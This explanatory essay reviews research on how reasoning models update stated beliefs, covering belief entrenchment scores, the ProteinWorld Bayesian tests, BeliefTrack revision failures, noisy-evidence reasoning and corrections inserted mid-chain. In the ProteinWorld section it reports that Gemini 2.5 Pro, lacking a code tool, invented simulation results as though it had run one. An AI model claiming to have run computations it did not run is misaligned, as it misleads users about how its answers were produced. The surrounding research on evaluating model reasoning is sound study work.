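The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80 percent will on average rise 6 points more, or fall 6 points less, than one that starts at 20 percent. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further towards the side they already favoured, which He et al. call *belief entrenchment*.

Some questions asked for forecasts of real events. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The table shows the scores for chains of thought without any special system prompt.

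| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

These effects are small, but they apply to a single step and may add up over a chain. With two other system prompts included, 51 of the 54 scores for chains of thought were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing view, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The published average of 0.086 for paper reviews appears to ignore the minus signs, and including them gives 0.057.

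R1 was the only reasoning-trained model tested, and it scored lower than V3, which has the same base model, in all three domains. Across all conditions, He and colleagues found R1 significantly less entrenched than the other models, which were about equal. This is encouraging but limited evidence about reasoning training, which they say they did not study systematically. If GPT-4o scored only the steps in R1's reply, most of R1's reasoning may have already taken place in its thinking block and gone unscored.

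The scoring method could also create entrenchment where there is none. GPT-4o was given all the steps at once and told to judge each one only by what came before it. If seeing the later steps pulled its early ratings even slightly towards the later ones, chains that ended high would seem to have started high, and the score would be positive. Giving GPT-4o one step at a time would remove this problem. The score can also miss predictable movement. A model that raised every belief by 10 points would score zero, because the constant in the formula would absorb the rise.

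### Why stated beliefs can drift

A stated belief can fail this test because nothing forces it to equal the average of the beliefs that will follow. It would need good judgement to have the martingale property, which an outcome forecast has by arithmetic. Suppose a model's stated probability for an event starts at 60 percent, always rises to 80 percent during its reasoning, and is always followed by the answer "yes". The stated belief rises predictably, but the outcome forecast for "yes" stays at 100 percent throughout because every continuation ends in that answer.

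Predictable drift is therefore a fault in the stated probabilities, but the fault may be in the first estimate rather than the reasoning. If events that the model first rates at 60 percent happen 80 percent of the time, its first estimates are too cautious. A later rise would correct them, but the model would still get a positive score. He et al. found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, which fits this explanation. On forecasts, however, model and prompt combinations with larger scores also had worse Brier scores, so excessive caution is unlikely to explain all of the drift.

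Stated probabilities can also contradict one another for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing various thresholds. Asked in separate conversations, the models gave answers that broke basic laws of probability in over half of the scenarios for almost every model and law. Asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in only 10 percent. Studies that ask for confidence separately at each cut in a chain may therefore record some inconsistency that would disappear if the model could see its previous answers.

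*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that an agent can report its beliefs truthfully even if those beliefs don't fit together as probabilities. Failing a consistency test therefore does not prove that the reports are false.

### Tests with a known posterior

Researchers can use the Martingale Score to detect predictable movement in a model's beliefs, but not to determine what those beliefs should have been. For that, they need problems with a correct posterior. Filbry and colleagues created one called ProteinWorld, in which a model identifies an invented protein from the results of invented experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the results and the exact statistical properties of every protein and experiment. Because each world is new, memorised facts don't help.

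In one small example, four proteins were equally likely at first, and an experiment gave the value −1.47. The likelihood of such a value was 0.354 for the first protein, 0.012 for another and almost zero for the other two. The correct probability for the first was therefore 0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012), or 97 percent. Gemma 4 31B gave it 64 percent without reasoning and 97 percent with reasoning. It then kept checking the result. Every model the researchers inspected used thousands of tokens on such checks after reaching the right posterior.

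On the simple version of the test, all three models with a reasoning mode came close to the correct posterior when they used it. Without reasoning, none of the five models tested was accurate, and by the end each gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. Reasoning also made models more consistent in a game of 20 Questions, where they were judged against their own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal.

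In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. The table shows one example for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 27% |

Without a Python tool, Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation. According to a summary of its reasoning, it then made up results as if it had run one. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of zero, when the correct probabilities were 16 and 26 percent. This error is especially harmful because later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. With a Python tool, the model wrote a correct simulation, and its average performance nearly matched that of the ideal agent.

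These results show that reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule very well when they have all the numbers. The models may still misjudge ordinary evidence, such as a witness statement, because nobody tells them how likely that statement would be under each theory of the crime.

### Keeping, changing and protecting a belief

A simpler kind of test uses no probabilities. In BeliefTrack, which Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, the model lists every hypothesis that is still possible. One task is to find the fault in an electrical circuit, and the other is to find a hidden rule about three numbers. Suppose the candidate rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum is more than 10, or that they span no more than 5. If the model is told that −1, 7, 8 fits the hidden rule, it should drop the third candidate, because those numbers span 9. If a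 later message corrects this and says that −1, 7, 8 breaks the rule, the model should restore the third candidate and drop the other two.

Xu and colleagues distinguish three failures. In a *failed stay*, the model changes its list after evidence that adds nothing. In a *failed update*, it does not correctly revise the list after a correction. In a *failed isolation*, irrelevant text such as an appeal to authority leads it to a wrong list. The table shows how often each failure occurred in the rule task.

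| Model | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on the rule task | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The strict scoring required an exactly correct list and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts failed. If attempts fail independently, a 60 percent failure rate per case corresponds to about 26 percent per attempt. Larger models also made mistakes, with error rates of 20 to 47 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in a pilot that added irrelevant text.

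The reinforcement learning in the last row rewarded the overlap between the model's list and the correct one instead of a final answer. It also reduced Qwen3.5-9B's failed updates from 63 to 21 percent on the circuit task, which the model had not practised. Models can evidently learn to revise beliefs in a way that carries over to another task. This result doesn't show whether they also learn this from the usual reward for right answers.

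In other tests, models give too much weight to what they already believe or what they read first. *DERELAB* (2026) found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should produce the same final belief in any order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they wrote out their reasoning, and found that reasoning made their beliefs depend less on the order of the evidence.

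### Evidence from an unreliable source

Evidence outside such tests may be wrong. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, had text-only models answer questions about images by questioning a small vision model that often made mistakes. Each reply came with a count of how many of five sampled replies agreed with it. In one case, the vision model repeatedly said that a woman was standing behind a man, but also that the two were walking arm in arm. A careful reasoner would conclude that they were probably side by side.

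The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored between 49 and 68 percent with the prompt that suited it best, while people using the same vision model scored between 69 and 92 percent. The human advantage is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions that at least one person had solved.

They also replayed the conversations and asked two of the models for their probabilities after each reply. On one set of everyday images, Qwen3.5-122B's probability for the right option rose steadily from 25 to 44 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose only to about 32 percent. But the smaller model was more confident in whatever it chose. In 46 percent of its conversations on these images, it was over 70 percent sure of some option after the first reply, compared with 13 percent for the larger model. It was also more confident in its wrong answers (93 percent) than in its right ones (89 percent), perhaps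 because it was instructed to answer once it was 90 percent sure.

This test has a correct answer but, unlike ProteinWorld, no correct posterior. The researchers also chose questions that the vision model usually got wrong, so even a perfect reasoner might sometimes have become more confident in a wrong option. The smaller model's higher confidence in its wrong answers is therefore clearer evidence of bad updating than the low probability it gave the right ones.

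### Corrections inserted mid-chain

All these tests give the model evidence in a prompt or a reply. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) instead puts the evidence inside the chain of thought. On problems from AIME 2024, the researchers tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, and two models distilled from R1. After each stretch of reasoning, they inserted a full correct solution, introduced by "Alternatively" as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

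The models often wrote thousands more tokens and doubted or rejected the correct solution. In one case, a model accepted the answer nearly 3,000 tokens later, saying it might be correct "given the time I have". The researchers saw only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the solution from some point in the chain onwards.

One study concludes that reasoning models lack a robust way to use corrections. That conclusion is too strong, because the study is small and mainly reports the length of the text that followed the solution, not how often models accepted it. Checking an unexpected solution is sensible, and the same caution helped the small distilled model that usually recovered from planted false corrections. A better test would insert a correct solution in some runs and a wrong one in others, at the same point in the same chain. A model that evaluates what it reads should accept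 the correct solution much more often.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changing the problem itself partway through the chain. In the coat question, for example, the prompt might give a rise of 30 percent and a later message would correct it to 20. They tested Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small on mathematics and programming, sending the message between 10 and 90 percent of the way through. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the message came late. When it came at the 30 percent point, about 80 percent of the resulting errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model fails to verify and use the new information.

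A short added instruction removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on AIME and programming. The models could therefore revise their work on the easier questions, and had probably failed to do so only because they treated the message as unreliable. On the harder tasks, they may also have had trouble redoing a long calculation.

### New facts and thought alone

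Tests that give a model outside evidence can show that it changed a belief too much or too little, which tests on ordinary chains of thought cannot. But most of these outside-evidence tests measure how a model responds to a new fact. A model could respond perfectly to new facts and still hold on to a bad first guess when it gets none.

ProteinWorld could help to close this gap. Its prompt contains all the evidence before the chain begins, so Gemma's rise from 64 percent without reasoning to 97 percent with it came from calculation alone. Researchers could cut the chains after every step, ask the model for its probabilities, and see whether those probabilities approach the correct posterior gradually or jump when the result appears in the text. The best examples would have a correct posterior of about 60 percent. If a model treated its own repeated checks as new evidence, its probability would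 reach 60 percent and then keep rising.
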